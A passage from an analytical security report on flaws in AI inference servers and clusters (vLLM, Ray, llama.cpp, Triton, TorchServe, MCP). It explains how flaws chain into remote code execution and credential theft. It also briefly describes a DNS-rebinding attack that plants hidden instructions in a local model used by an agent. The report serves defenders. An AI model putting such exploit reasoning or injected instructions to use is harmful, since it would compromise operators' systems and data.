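LightLLM's WebSocket flaw fits the second explanation better, since copying ZeroMQ code unchanged could not have produced it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a similar flaw in vLLM's own code. Versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 passed pickles through TCPStore, a PyTorch tool that processes use to share small pieces of information. The developers fixed the flaw by limiting which network interface TCPStore listened on.

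But different messaging systems don't rule out copying. lucrbvi's proposed change for LightLLM also removed pickle from messages sent through TCPStore, in a file called `pynccl.py`. The vulnerable vLLM component had a similar name, `PyNcclPipe`. Both names refer to NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, so two teams could have chosen them separately. Determining whether code was copied would require comparing the two files and their histories.

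The same mistake can also recur inside one project. vLLM can use Mooncake, a separate system for moving KV caches between machines. In March 2025, OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) reported that vLLM's Mooncake integration accepted pickles over ZeroMQ. Six weeks later, OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025) reported a second flaw of the same kind in that integration, which used `recv_pyobj()` and received the highest possible score of 10. The developers had presumably repaired the first flaw without finding every other place the integration unpickled messages.

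Developers may also have copied from a common source instead of from each other. Oligo Security's researchers point out that documentation rarely warns about functions like `recv_pyobj()` and that AI coding tools tend to repeat common examples, including unsafe ones. Two projects could get almost the same lines this way without any contact. The function is also inherited from pyzmq, whose developers wrote it as a general convenience, not for servers that strangers might reach.

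Copying is well documented for SGLang's original flaw and plausible for Modular Max Server. Convenience explains the later cases at least as well as copying does, especially those in SGLang's two separately maintained components. The number of cases doesn't show which explanation is right, because researchers who had read about ShadowMQ knew what to look for, and nobody has published a comparable count of inference servers without the flaw.

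Maintainers can find copied flaws by tracing each copy of the original file, but that would not have been enough for SGLang, where Orca Security counted more than 20 calls to pickle across different modules. Not all of those calls read data from a network, so someone has to check each one to find those that do.

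## Interfaces designed for trusted networks

Many programs in an AI cluster accept commands from anyone who can connect to them, because their developers assumed the network would keep outsiders out. The pickle sockets in inference servers were built on the same assumption, but their messages were never meant to run code. Ray, a widely used system for spreading work across machines, has the main purpose of running whatever code it receives. Its maintainers and outside researchers have therefore disagreed since 2023 about whether its open interface is a vulnerability.

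### How a private service becomes public

On a research group's own machines behind a firewall, everyone who can reach a service may well be allowed to use it, and authenticating every internal message takes extra work. Similarly, a computer's owner presumably chose to run any software that can reach a service on localhost.

Containers change this arrangement. A container normally has its own localhost, so programs outside the container can't reach a service that listens there. To make the service reachable, operators set it to listen on every network interface and open a port on the host machine. Docker, the best-known container program, opens that port on all the host's addresses unless the operator names one. A cloud host may have a public address, in which case a single firewall rule may be all that separates the service from the internet, and a developer may loosen that rule to check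 on a cluster from home.

Ollama, whose memory leak exposed other users' conversations, has no authentication by default, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026). The Japanese technology site @IT (2026) explains that Ollama's developers designed it for local use, but people often open it to a network to run it in a container or share it among several clients.

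| Interface | What a request can do | Expected users | How others reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray's job interface | Run a command on a cluster | Developers on a private network | Ports open to the internet; web pages in a developer's browser |
| llama.cpp's RPC server | Store and process a model's numbers | The operator's other machines | Any machine that could connect to the port |
| Cloud metadata service | Return temporary credentials | Programs on the same machine | Servers that fetched any address a user supplied |
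| MCP's local transport | Start a program | The computer's owner | Web applications that accepted settings from remote users |

### Ray's job interface

Ray is open-source software, maintained by the company Anyscale, for running Python programs on many machines at once, for example to train a model or try hundreds of settings in parallel. To start a job, a developer sends a web request to the head node, the machine that coordinates the cluster. The request contains a command, and Ray runs it. Until late 2025, Ray had no built-in way to check who had sent the request.

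Anyone who could reach Ray's job interface could run code on the cluster without finding a bug. Closing only that interface would not have prevented this. Ray's *Security* guide warns that the web dashboard and interactive client give the same access, and that Ray exchanges Python objects using cloudpickle, an extended version of pickle.

The security company Bishop Fox reported the missing authentication, which is listed as CVE-2023-48022 with a CVSS score of 9.8. According to SecurityWeek, Bishop Fox said it had reported related problems, but Anyscale closed those reports because Anyscale considered unauthenticated remote code execution intentional.

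In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale called the five reported problems bugs, not vulnerabilities, and said it had already fixed four. The fifth was Ray's missing authentication. According to Plushcap's summary of the post, Anyscale considered this a design decision because Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster. Anyscale still planned to add authentication later as an extra layer of defence.

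Ray 2.52.0 added that feature about two years later. Operators can now require a secret token with every request, but the setting is off by default. VulnCheck recorded this default as a new vulnerability, CVE-2025-34351. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that MITRE asked for the record to be withdrawn because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model. The withdrawn record also conflicted with the 2023 one, which still stands. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), last changed in October 2026, marks that flaw as disputed and includes Anyscale's objection.

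Anyscale is right that no patch could make Ray reject harmful code, since Ray can't distinguish an experiment from an attack. But a token check can control who submits jobs without evaluating the code. A user had also asked about built-in authorisation in the Ray forum thread *Securing the Ray clusters*, and learned that Ray had none and that users had to secure their own clusters.

Because of the dispute, operators had no patch for CVE-2023-48022 before Ray 2.52.0, and a team that installed every update could still have an open job interface. Ray's developers still describe the token as an addition to a controlled network, not a replacement for one. They also warn that Ray doesn't isolate jobs on the same cluster from each other, so a token doesn't protect one authorised user from another.

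### The ShadowRay campaigns

In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers were submitting their own jobs to Ray clusters on the open internet. It named the campaign ShadowRay and described it as the first known to target AI workloads in use. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords and data.

Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers. Oligo found the campaign in early November 2025, but it may have begun in September 2024. After gaining access through the job interface, the attackers used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every machine in a cluster. They used captured clusters to search for more. To avoid notice, they limited their cryptocurrency mining to about 60% of a cluster's processors. On at least one system, Ray's dashboard showed GPUs as idle although a hidden miner appeared to be using them.

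One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Another server gave the attackers access to 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz also report that the attackers stole database passwords from the settings of running jobs.

Removing the attackers' accounts barely slowed them down. On 5 November, GitLab closed the account they used to distribute their software, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened another account within two hours.

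The scale of the problem is less certain, and the count of exposed servers is weaker evidence than the compromised clusters. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand during the first campaign. Some were *honeypots*, decoys that researchers set up to record attacks, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised. They describe the growth as tenfold, which doesn't fit a starting figure of a few thousand. Oligo also has a commercial interest in reporting a large number.

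### Web pages that reach local programs

Outsiders can sometimes reach Ray even when it isn't exposed to the internet. A developer who runs Ray on a laptop probably also uses a web browser there, and a web page can make the browser send requests to programs on the same machine.

Browsers normally stop a page from reading replies from another site. *DNS rebinding* gets around this by changing the network address behind a site's name. The name first points to the attacker's server, which supplies the page, and then to the visitor's computer. The browser treats both addresses as the same site, so the page can communicate with a local program.

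Ray's developers had tried to block browsers by rejecting requests whose User-Agent header began with "Mozilla". This header identifies the program making a request, and browsers conventionally begin theirs with that word. But INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) explains that web standards allow a page to change the header, and attackers could exploit this through Firefox and Safari.

Anyscale fixed CVE-2025-62593 in Ray 2.52.0, the same release that added token authentication. The flaw could affect developers who kept Ray on a private machine, so the argument that users should secure their own networks was much weaker in this case. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later confirmed that attackers were exploiting it. CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix it, which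 The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* calls one of the agency's tightest deadlines.

Researchers at Oasis Security used DNS rebinding to reach Ollama through NemoClaw, an NVIDIA tool for AI agents. SC Media's *Nvidia NemoClaw vulnerability allows full control of AI agent's local model server* describes how a malicious website could add hidden instructions to a model on the developer's computer. The agent would receive those instructions with every message and might write insecure code or leak conversations.

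### An unchecked copy in llama.cpp

llama.cpp is a C and C++ program for running language models on one's own computers. Its optional RPC (remote procedure call) server lets one machine use the memory and processors of another, which helps when a model is too large for either. The client sends tensors and requests operations on them. Like Ray's job interface, the RPC server did not authenticate its clients, but its job is to do arithmetic, not to run arbitrary commands.

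CVE-2026-137567 let attackers run code. Before copying a tensor at a client's request, the server should check that the destination lies inside the buffer reserved for it.

*Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the server skipped its check if the destination tensor had zero elements. The server still made the copy, so a client could choose a destination outside the buffer and overwrite other data. Skipping the check may have looked harmless because an empty tensor needs no space.

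The server also gave its buffers' locations to any client that requested them, which made the flaw easier to exploit. An attacker could then crash the server or take it over. Authentication would have limited the attack to clients with valid credentials, and a complete bounds check would have stopped this copy even from an unauthenticated client.

Faisal gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8, while ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives it 9.3 on the newer version of the scale. The flaw affected builds b11450 to b12657. The developers released the fix, b12658, on 24 November 2026, two days before VulnCheck disclosed the flaw. No attacks were known as of 27 November. People who had never started the RPC server were not exposed.

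llama.cpp's documentation had already called the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and told users never to run it on an open network. Ray's maintainers gave similar advice, but llama.cpp's maintainers still fixed the flaw. The two cases are different, since an RPC client has no legitimate reason to write outside a buffer, whereas a Ray user does need to run code.

The RPC server had similar flaws before. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes one in which the server skipped all bounds checks when a tensor's buffer field was zero. The developers fixed it in b8492. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) covers another, fixed in b8585, in which the server used memory it had already released. Attackers could exploit both without authentication. If the published range of affected versions for CVE-2026-137567 is right, developers introduced that flaw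 after both fixes, so fixing reported errors one at a time did not keep new ones out of the component.

Some reports about the server were treated with little urgency. The llama.cpp release notes for build b8464 mention a crash that someone had reported as a security problem, for which a maintainer had suggested submitting an ordinary patch. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* records another crash, whose GitHub report closed automatically after nobody acted on it.

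### Images and cloud credentials

The vLLM flaw that let users make the server contact internal services was a case of *server-side request forgery* (SSRF). LMDeploy, the inference server that also had a pickle flaw in 2026, had an SSRF flaw in its support for models that process images.

LMDeploy's `load_image()` function fetched pictures from links that users sent, without checking whether the links led to private addresses. According to The Hacker News (2026), this flaw, CVE-2026-33626, affected versions up to 0.12.0 and has a CVSS score of 7.5.

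The *metadata service* has one of the most valuable private addresses on a rented cloud machine. It gives programs on the machine information about that machine, including temporary credentials for the operator's cloud account. Developers therefore don't have to store permanent passwords in their programs. This arrangement relies on the operator controlling every request that leaves the machine, but in an SSRF attack, an outsider chooses the address to which the operator's software sends a request.

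If the reply also reaches the attacker, the stolen credentials may work far beyond the inference server. The attacker could read the operator's stored files or start new machines, depending on the server's permissions. Amazon's newer metadata service makes this harder by requiring a session token, which a program must get through a different kind of request that a function that only fetches pictures can't normally make. Operators who still allow the older version don't get this protection.

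The cloud security company Sysdig recorded an attempt to exploit LMDeploy on one of its honeypots 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub. In ten requests over eight minutes, the attacker tried to reach Amazon's metadata service and a Redis database, tested whether the server could contact outside addresses, and then scanned the server's own ports.

Attackers did this without a published demonstration of the attack, although the advisory named the vulnerable function and included a sample of its code. Sysdig argues that a language model could turn an advisory this detailed into a working attack. That is plausible, but the recorded requests don't establish that this attacker used a language model. The target was a decoy, so the case is evidence of how quickly attackers try new flaws, but not of a successful theft.

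*MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported in August that attackers were using SSRF to steal credentials through CVE-2026-64849, a flaw in MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments. Ray can expose the same kind of credentials more directly, because an attacker's job already runs on the machine. Bishop Fox warned that a Ray cluster in Amazon's cloud could give attackers highly privileged credentials, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*.

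### Starting tools through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Anthropic created it in late 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

An application can use MCP to contact a tool over a network or to start one on the same computer. The local method is called STDIO, after the standard input and output channels through which the two programs exchange messages. To start the tool, the application runs a command from its settings as a *subprocess*, a separate program that normally has the same access rights as the application.

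On a personal computer, the owner who writes these settings can already run any command, so STDIO does not let them do anything new. It becomes dangerous when a web application accepts the settings from its users, because a remote user can then choose a command for the application's server to run.

In 2026, researchers at OX Security, which sells tools for checking code, objected that MCP's official software kits passed commands to the operating system without checking them. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* explains that the command runs before the exchange of messages that would show whether the new program is an MCP tool. If that exchange fails, the application gets an error only after the command has run. Programs that load a pickle and then inspect the result make the same mistake, because loading a pickle can run code.

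OX Security ran commands on six live services and attributes more than ten CVEs to this design. It also cites over 150 million downloads and more than 7,000 exposed servers. The headline of VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* gives a much larger server count. None of these totals shows how many servers let an untrusted person choose the command. The six services and the individual CVEs are better evidence that some did.

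According to OX Security, Anthropic confirmed that the behaviour was by design and declined to change the protocol. It reportedly considered STDIO a secure default and held developers responsible for checking their users' input. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic had not issued a public statement and that the only word it had put on record was "expected".

Another security company, ARMO, defended the design. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, ARMO argued that STDIO is no more dangerous than `npm install`, a command that downloads JavaScript packages and can run code from them. The comparison works for developers choosing tools for their own computers, but less well for a web application that runs a command chosen by someone else. Still, the application's developers, not MCP's, decided to accept that command.

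OX Security's best argument is that many teams made this decision independently. If the official kits had required developers to list the permitted commands, some of those applications would probably have been safe even if their teams hadn't noticed the danger. Such a list would be less useful on a personal computer, where people often want to add new tools.

LiteLLM forwards requests to many different models, and its developers had to make their own repair. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) describes two web interfaces for testing an MCP tool before saving it. Both accepted a full set of STDIO settings, including the command, from anyone with a valid key, and a separate flaw could remove the need for a key. CISA confirmed in June 2026 that attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-42271. The developers had already restricted both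 interfaces to administrators in version 1.83.7, but an administrator can still use them to run a command on the server.

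## How separate flaws combine into one attack

In February 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed an attack that combined two flaws. One, in the server's error reporting, exposed a number from the server's memory. The other, in a video decoder, let a malformed video damage that memory, which by itself would most likely have crashed the program. An attacker who used both could run commands on the server.

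Every flaw has *preconditions*, what an attacker must already have to use it, and *effects*, what the attacker has afterwards. A precondition may be a connection to a port, a valid key or a fact such as the name of a file. Two flaws form a chain when an effect of one is a precondition of the other.

Let *A* be the set of everything an attacker has so far, and let a flaw have preconditions *P* and effects *E*. The attacker can use the flaw if *P* ⊆ *A*, meaning that *A* contains everything in *P*. Afterwards the attacker has *A* ∪ *E*, which is *A* with the new effects added. The attack succeeds if some sequence of these steps adds the attacker's goal, such as control of the server, to *A*.

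Fixing a flaw breaks an attack chain only if the attacker can't get the same effect from something else in the system. A step in the chain can also be an ordinary feature or default setting, rather than a bug, if it gives the attacker something useful.

Looking for chains of flaws takes much longer than looking for single flaws. Fifty known flaws make 2,450 ordered pairs, not counting chains of three. Most pairs are unrelated, but vulnerability records rarely help a reviewer find the related ones. A CVSS score reflects whether an attacker needs network access, an account or a victim's help. It doesn't reflect whether the attacker needs to know an address in the server's memory, which was the precondition that mattered in vLLM.

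| Step in the vLLM attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Send an invalid image | Access to the server's web interface | An address in the server's memory |
| Send a link to a malformed video | The same access; a server running a video model; a good idea of where code sits in memory | The ability to run commands |

### An address in an error message

An attacker who can overwrite part of a program's memory usually wants to redirect the program to code that is already there, which requires knowing the code's address. Operating systems make this hard with *address space layout randomisation* (ASLR), which puts the parts of a program at different random positions each time it starts. Without ASLR, an attacker could look up the address in their own copy of the software and use it to attack others running the same software.

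vLLM gave such an address away when it received a picture it couldn't read. It passes pictures to PIL, Python's usual image library. PIL's error message names the object that it failed to identify, and Python's standard description of an object includes its location in memory. This helps a programmer tell two objects apart, and the programmer can normally inspect the program's memory anyway. vLLM sent the whole message back to whoever had submitted the picture.

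The leaked address was useful to an attacker because the uploaded data lay at a fairly predictable distance from the standard C library, whose code the attacker could use. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), which reproduces the developers' advisory, the leak cut the number of possible positions for the library from about 4 billion to about eight. That is a drop from roughly 2^32 to 2^3, so one error message revealed about 29 of the 32 random bits.

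Suppose each wrong guess crashed the server, which then took a minute to restart with a new random layout. An attacker would need, on average, as many attempts as there were possibilities. This would take about 7,600 years without the leak, but about eight minutes with it if the attacker obtained a new error message after each restart.

### A brightness plane in a colour buffer

The memory damage came from FFmpeg's JPEG2000 decoder. When a user sent a link to a video, vLLM downloaded the file and gave it to OpenCV, which passed it to its bundled copy of FFmpeg. A video's frames can be stored as JPEG2000 images, so anyone who could send vLLM a video could reach that decoder.

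Video software often stores a picture as three *planes*: Y holds the brightness of each pixel, and U and V hold colour. People notice fine detail in brightness more than in colour, so the colour planes commonly have half the width and height of Y. For a picture *W* pixels wide and *H* pixels high, at one byte per value, Y takes *W* × *H* bytes and U takes a quarter of that.

A JPEG2000 file contains a short section that assigns its channels to these planes. A malformed file could assign the brightness data to U. The decoder followed the instruction without checking that the data would fit, and wrote a full-size plane into a quarter-size buffer. The excess was

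*W* × *H* − (*W*/2 × *H*/2) = 0.75 × *W* × *H*.

The advisory's example is a picture of 150 by 64 pixels. Its brightness plane takes 9,600 bytes, but the buffer for U holds only 75 × 32 = 2,400, so the remaining 7,200 bytes overwrite the memory after the buffer. This excess grows in proportion to the picture's area, not exponentially as the advisory says, so doubling both the width and the height quadruples it.

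The formula is also a simplification. In its summary of Google's report on an FFmpeg flaw with the same cause, Wiz gives an excess of 1,024 bytes for a 64 by 32 pixel example, where the formula predicts 1,536. Wiz's figure is lower because the buffers it lists are larger than the planes require. FFmpeg probably pads each row to a convenient length. The 7,200 bytes are therefore the difference in size between two planes, and the true overflow may be somewhat smaller.

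An attacker then had to make the excess bytes overwrite something the program would later rely on. The leaked address made it practical to choose a useful replacement.

### Who could reach the two flaws

The attack needed no account on a default vLLM server, because vLLM doesn't require a key unless the operator sets one. Setting a key didn't prevent the attack either, since a second route, called invocations, processed requests before checking the key. Testing the main route wouldn't have revealed this flaw, because that route correctly rejected requests without a valid key.

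Most importantly, the attack worked only on servers running a model that accepts video. One vLLM contributor estimated that most users run text models, and servers running those were not at risk. The flaw affected versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0.

OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* doesn't support the claim in its title. Its closest figure is more than three million downloads of vLLM a month, and it doesn't estimate how many servers ran video models. On 3 February, a day after the disclosure, CISA noted in MITRE's record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), that it knew of no exploitation. CISA also judged that attackers could automate the attack.

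### Ratings for the parts and the whole

vLLM's developers gave the combined attack a CVSS score of 9.8. They didn't give a CVE number for the decoder flaw, but it is almost certainly CVE-2025-9951, the FFmpeg flaw that Google reported in August 2025. Both involve the same section of a JPEG2000 file and the same plane written into the same wrong buffer, and OpenCV's bundled FFmpeg was from an affected series. One detail doesn't quite fit. The vLLM advisory also mentions libopenjp2, a separate JPEG2000 library that FFmpeg can use, whereas CVE-2025-9951 is in FFmpeg's own decoder. The match in the mechanism is close enough that this looks like a loose description.

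Google rated the decoder flaw alone 7.2 on version 4.0 of CVSS, which is not directly comparable to the score from vLLM's developers, who used version 3.1. SUSE, which publishes a Linux distribution, rated the decoder flaw 6.3 on version 4.0 and 6.5 on version 3.1. Kai Aizen, a researcher who later found the same address leak elsewhere in vLLM, rated the leak alone 5.3 on version 3.1. On version 3.1, then, flaws rated 5.3 and 6.5 combined into an attack rated 9.8.

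The formula behind these scores shows where the gap comes from. For flaws like these, CVSS 3.1 adds a number for how easy the flaw is to exploit to a number for the damage, then rounds up to one decimal place. All three ratings describe an attack over a network that is simple, needs no account and needs no victim's help, so the first number is 3.89 each time. The damage is

6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)),

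where *C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one.

| What the score covers | *C* | *I* | *A* | Damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address leak alone | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 5.3 |
| Decoder flaw alone (SUSE) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 2.51 | 6.5 |
| Damage from both, simply added to one list | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 3.37 | 7.3 |
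| The two used as a chain | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 5.87 | 9.8 |

The third row is a hypothetical case, scored at 7.3, in which an attacker uses both flaws but neither helps the other. The combined attack scores 2.5 points higher only because the address lets an attacker aim the overflow, which neither flaw's separate score can reflect.

Google rated attacks on the decoder flaw as highly complex and as requiring some access rights. Under CVSS 4.0, an attack counts as complex if it has to defeat a defence such as ASLR. If that was Google's reason, vLLM's error message removed most of the difficulty, and a default vLLM server removed the need for access rights. In September 2025, CISA judged in MITRE's record that attackers could not automate exploitation of the decoder flaw, but five months later it judged that they could automate the vLLM chain.

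Like Debian's maintainers, Red Hat and Rapid7 rated the decoder flaw by itself. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9951 FFmpeg* (2025) rates it medium, and Rapid7's *FFmpeg* (2025) gives it 8 on an older scale. An operator who fixed only flaws rated critical would have left the decoder unpatched until vLLM's advisory appeared.

The 9.8 severity score can also mislead people, because it's far too high for a server that runs only text models. The record's category may confuse them too. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* classes the flaw as sensitive information in a log file, although its description mentions remote code execution. A team that sorted its work by category could easily have grouped it with minor leaks.

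### What vLLM's repairs left open

Fixing either the address leak or the decoder overflow would have broken the attack chain. Without the leaked address, an attacker who triggered the overflow could still have crashed the server, but would have faced about 4 billion possible addresses. Fixing the decoder would have made the leaked address useless for this attack. Running the decoder in a sandbox could also have limited the damage. vLLM's developers addressed both flaws in version 0.14.1, but each change turned out to have a weakness.

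On 9 January 2026, they dealt with the leak by adding a function that removes memory addresses from error messages and applying it in four places in the code that imitates OpenAI's interface. Six days later, they added a second interface, compatible with Anthropic's, that returned error messages without the filter. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), which contains Aizen's report, lists five places that were unfiltered by late May, including two in a feature for live speech recognition.

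vLLM had a general error handler that would have applied the filter, but it ran only when the code for a request didn't deal with the error itself. The new code did deal with its own errors. Live speech used a different kind of connection, which the general handler didn't cover at all. Versions up to 0.23.0 had the leak, and the developers have since written a fix. Aizen also suggested filtering every error response just before it leaves the server, so that developers who add an interface don't have to remember the function.

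The repair to the decoder was to require a newer OpenCV, which OX Security describes as a fixed release. But a user who unpacked the opencv-python-headless 4.13.0.92 wheel for Arm processors reported that it still contained the unrepaired FFmpeg 5.1.6. The wheel for Intel and AMD machines may have been different. If the report is right, some servers with the updated vLLM still had the faulty decoder, and only the filter on error messages protected them from the original attack. That filter had gaps until after version 0.23.0. Nobody has reported an attack that combined the faulty decoder with the gaps in the filter.

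rdwj (2026) reported in *Make opencv-python-headless an optional dependency* that the newer OpenCV crashed vLLM at startup on machines in FIPS mode, which enforces US government standards for cryptography. The OpenCV wheel contained an old copy of the encryption library OpenSSL, which failed the mandatory self-test. Going back to OpenCV 4.12 would have brought back the flaw in another bundled library that the upgrade was meant to fix.

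rdwj proposed that vLLM install OpenCV only for people who want video. vLLM's developers had already tried to make a different video package, PyAV, the default, but concerns about its licence led them to make it optional again. A maintainer replied that they therefore still needed OpenCV. The proposal was open in late May 2026.

### A leaked name in NVIDIA Triton

Triton is NVIDIA's inference server for models from many frameworks. In August 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz described an attack chain against it that, like vLLM's, started with an error message that leaked internal information. The second step used a documented feature, whereas vLLM's required malformed media.

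Triton's Python backend, which runs models written in Python, consists of two processes that exchange data through *shared memory*, an area that more than one process can read and write. Each area has a name, and any program on the machine with the right permissions can open it by that name. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that a very large request could make the backend fail with an error containing the full name of its private area. The name ended in a long random identifier, so nobody could realistically have guessed it.

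Triton also lets a client on the same machine put a large input in shared memory and send Triton the name of that memory region, which is faster than sending the data over a network connection. Triton didn't check whether the named region belonged to the client. A remote attacker could therefore supply the leaked name of Triton's own private region and use ordinary requests to make Triton read from it or write to it.

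That memory held the messages the two processes used to control each other. Wiz outlined ways to turn access to it into remote code execution but withheld the details, so the only evidence for this last step is the researchers' claim and NVIDIA's acceptance of the report. NVIDIA acknowledged the report within a day and released version 25.07 with the fixes on 4 August, 81 days after Wiz reported the chain.

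The three flaws in the chain have separate CVE numbers and severity scores. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) gives a score of 8.1 for writing outside the permitted memory, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23334* (2025) gives 5.9 for reading outside it. OSV's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) gives 7.5 for the oversized request that led to the leak. None of the three scores is in the critical range, although Wiz calls the chain as a whole critical.

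The scores of 7.5 for Triton's leak and 5.3 for vLLM's are hard to reconcile, because in both cases an error message reveals one internal detail that is useful only for a further step. The loss of confidentiality is rated high in the Triton score and low in Aizen's score for vLLM, and that single choice produces the 2.2-point difference. A rater who knows the next step may well give a leak a higher score, but the published records don't include the reasons for either rating.

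The most reliable single repair is for Triton to refuse any request to register its own private memory. Removing the name from the error message also breaks the chain Wiz described, but the server's security then depends on keeping that name secret. A later flaw suggests that this was a real weakness. In September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23329, which let an attacker corrupt memory by "identifying and accessing" the same shared area, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-23329*. Operators who had updated Triton only to version 25.07 needed to update again to 25.08.

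### Unsafe defaults in TorchServe

TorchServe, which Amazon and Meta maintained together, was a server for PyTorch models. In October 2023, Oligo Security published an attack chain against it called ShellTorch. Each step relied on behavior that TorchServe's default settings or libraries allowed, and none involved secret addresses or names.

The attack began with an open management interface, which lets an operator add and remove models while the server is running. By default, it listened on every network interface and required no password, although the documentation described it as reachable only from the same machine.

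Anyone who could reach a TorchServe server could tell it to download a model from any web address, because its list of permitted addresses allowed everything by default. This flaw, CVE-2023-43654, has a severity score of 9.8. Since a TorchServe model can include code, an attacker could use this flaw alone to run their own program on the server.

Oligo Security found another way to finish the attack. A model could contain a settings file in YAML, a text format, which TorchServe read with a Java library called SnakeYAML. The library could create arbitrary Java objects from the file, much as pickle does in Python, so a malicious file could run code. This inherited flaw, CVE-2022-1471, has a severity score of 9.9. Upgrading SnakeYAML would have been worthwhile but would not have stopped ShellTorch, because the attacker could still put code in the model itself.

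These scores were already near the maximum, so ShellTorch shows a different problem with component ratings, which is that they can depend on how the software is configured. The 9.8 for the download flaw assumes that an attacker can reach the management interface over a network without a password. The default settings allowed this, but they had no CVE number of their own. If an operator had restricted the interface to the same machine, the flaw would have been much less serious.

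Restricting the interface in this way was the single change that broke both versions of the chain. Meta corrected the default on 2 October 2023, and Amazon had already updated its ready-made containers in September. Upgrading did not fix the download flaw, because version 0.8.2 only added a warning. In *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in Python TorchServe Library*, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore told administrators to change their settings as well, to close the interface and permit only trusted addresses.

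The second of those settings later proved unreliable. According to a vulnerability record on releasealert.dev, an address containing certain characters could get a file past the list and into TorchServe's model store. A second request could then load the file without giving an address. The developers fixed this too, but until then an operator who relied only on the list would have been exposed.

Oligo Security's figures for exposed servers range from "thousands" to "tens of thousands" in the same article. The Register reported that none of the three companies involved had seen signs of anyone exploiting ShellTorch.

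TorchServe no longer has anyone to fix new flaws. The project's page carried a notice of limited maintenance by 3 March 2025, when ily666666 (2025) asked the developers for an explanation in *Why is TorchServe No Longer Actively Maintained?*. A scan from 11 August 2025 by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, found the project archived. PyTorch's developers rule out further security patches on the page they left up.

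The last releases are safer than the ones Oligo Security studied because they require a token by default and don't let clients add models unless the operator turns that feature on. But the example commands on the same page for starting a language model turn the token requirement off. People who copy them lose one of the two protections, and if a new flaw gets around the other, they'll have to fix the flaw themselves or switch to different software.

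### What each maintainer could see

It is hard to attribute vLLM's attack chain to a mistake by any one project. Python's developers put memory addresses in object descriptions, and PIL's developers put object descriptions in error messages, both to help programmers. FFmpeg's developers did make an error, but they fixed it five months before vLLM 0.14.1 and had no reason to know that a language-model server was exposing memory addresses. OpenCV's packagers were responsible for bundling an old copy of FFmpeg. They could have found the decoder flaw by checking versions, but not the address leak.

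vLLM's developers were in the best position to notice the combination, since their code connected all of these parts. But it would have required someone to ask what an attacker could do with an address in an error message, and the answer depended on a decoder two packages away. Their tests would have shown an invalid image producing a helpful error and a valid video playing correctly.

NVIDIA maintained both halves of the Triton chain, so splitting a system among many projects isn't the whole explanation. The error message came from the Python backend, and the main server lacked the necessary check. A reviewer of the backend might have considered the name in the message harmless, since only programs on the same machine should have been able to use it. A reviewer of the shared-memory feature might have assumed that clients would know only the names of areas they had created. Both assumptions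 were reasonable for reviewers who hadn't read the two pieces of code together.

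## Finding inherited components and their flaws

Operators can't fix an inherited flaw, or consider how it might combine with another, unless they know they have the component. Package lists identify some inherited components. Other tools examine compiled files, copied code and model files, and still others search for unreported flaws.

### What a software bill of materials records

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. It normally gives each component's name, version and producer, and records which components contain which others. A *dependency scanner* compares such a list with a database of known vulnerabilities and reports any matches. Many scanners first build the list themselves.

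The *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which CISA wrote with 17 other agencies, replaced a US baseline from 2021. TechInformed reports that the document raised the minimum number of data fields from seven to 17. The guidance covers AI software but creates no legal duty. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which the guidance cites, requires manufacturers of digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

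One new field holds a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's bytes. If a file on a server has the hash given in the list, it is almost certainly the listed file, whatever its name. Another field records whether the author made the list before, during or after the software was built. The timing matters when a build goes wrong, as apparently happened with the OpenCV package whose instructions named a newer FFmpeg than the package contained. A list made from the instructions would have given the wrong version, but one made from the finished package could have given the right one.

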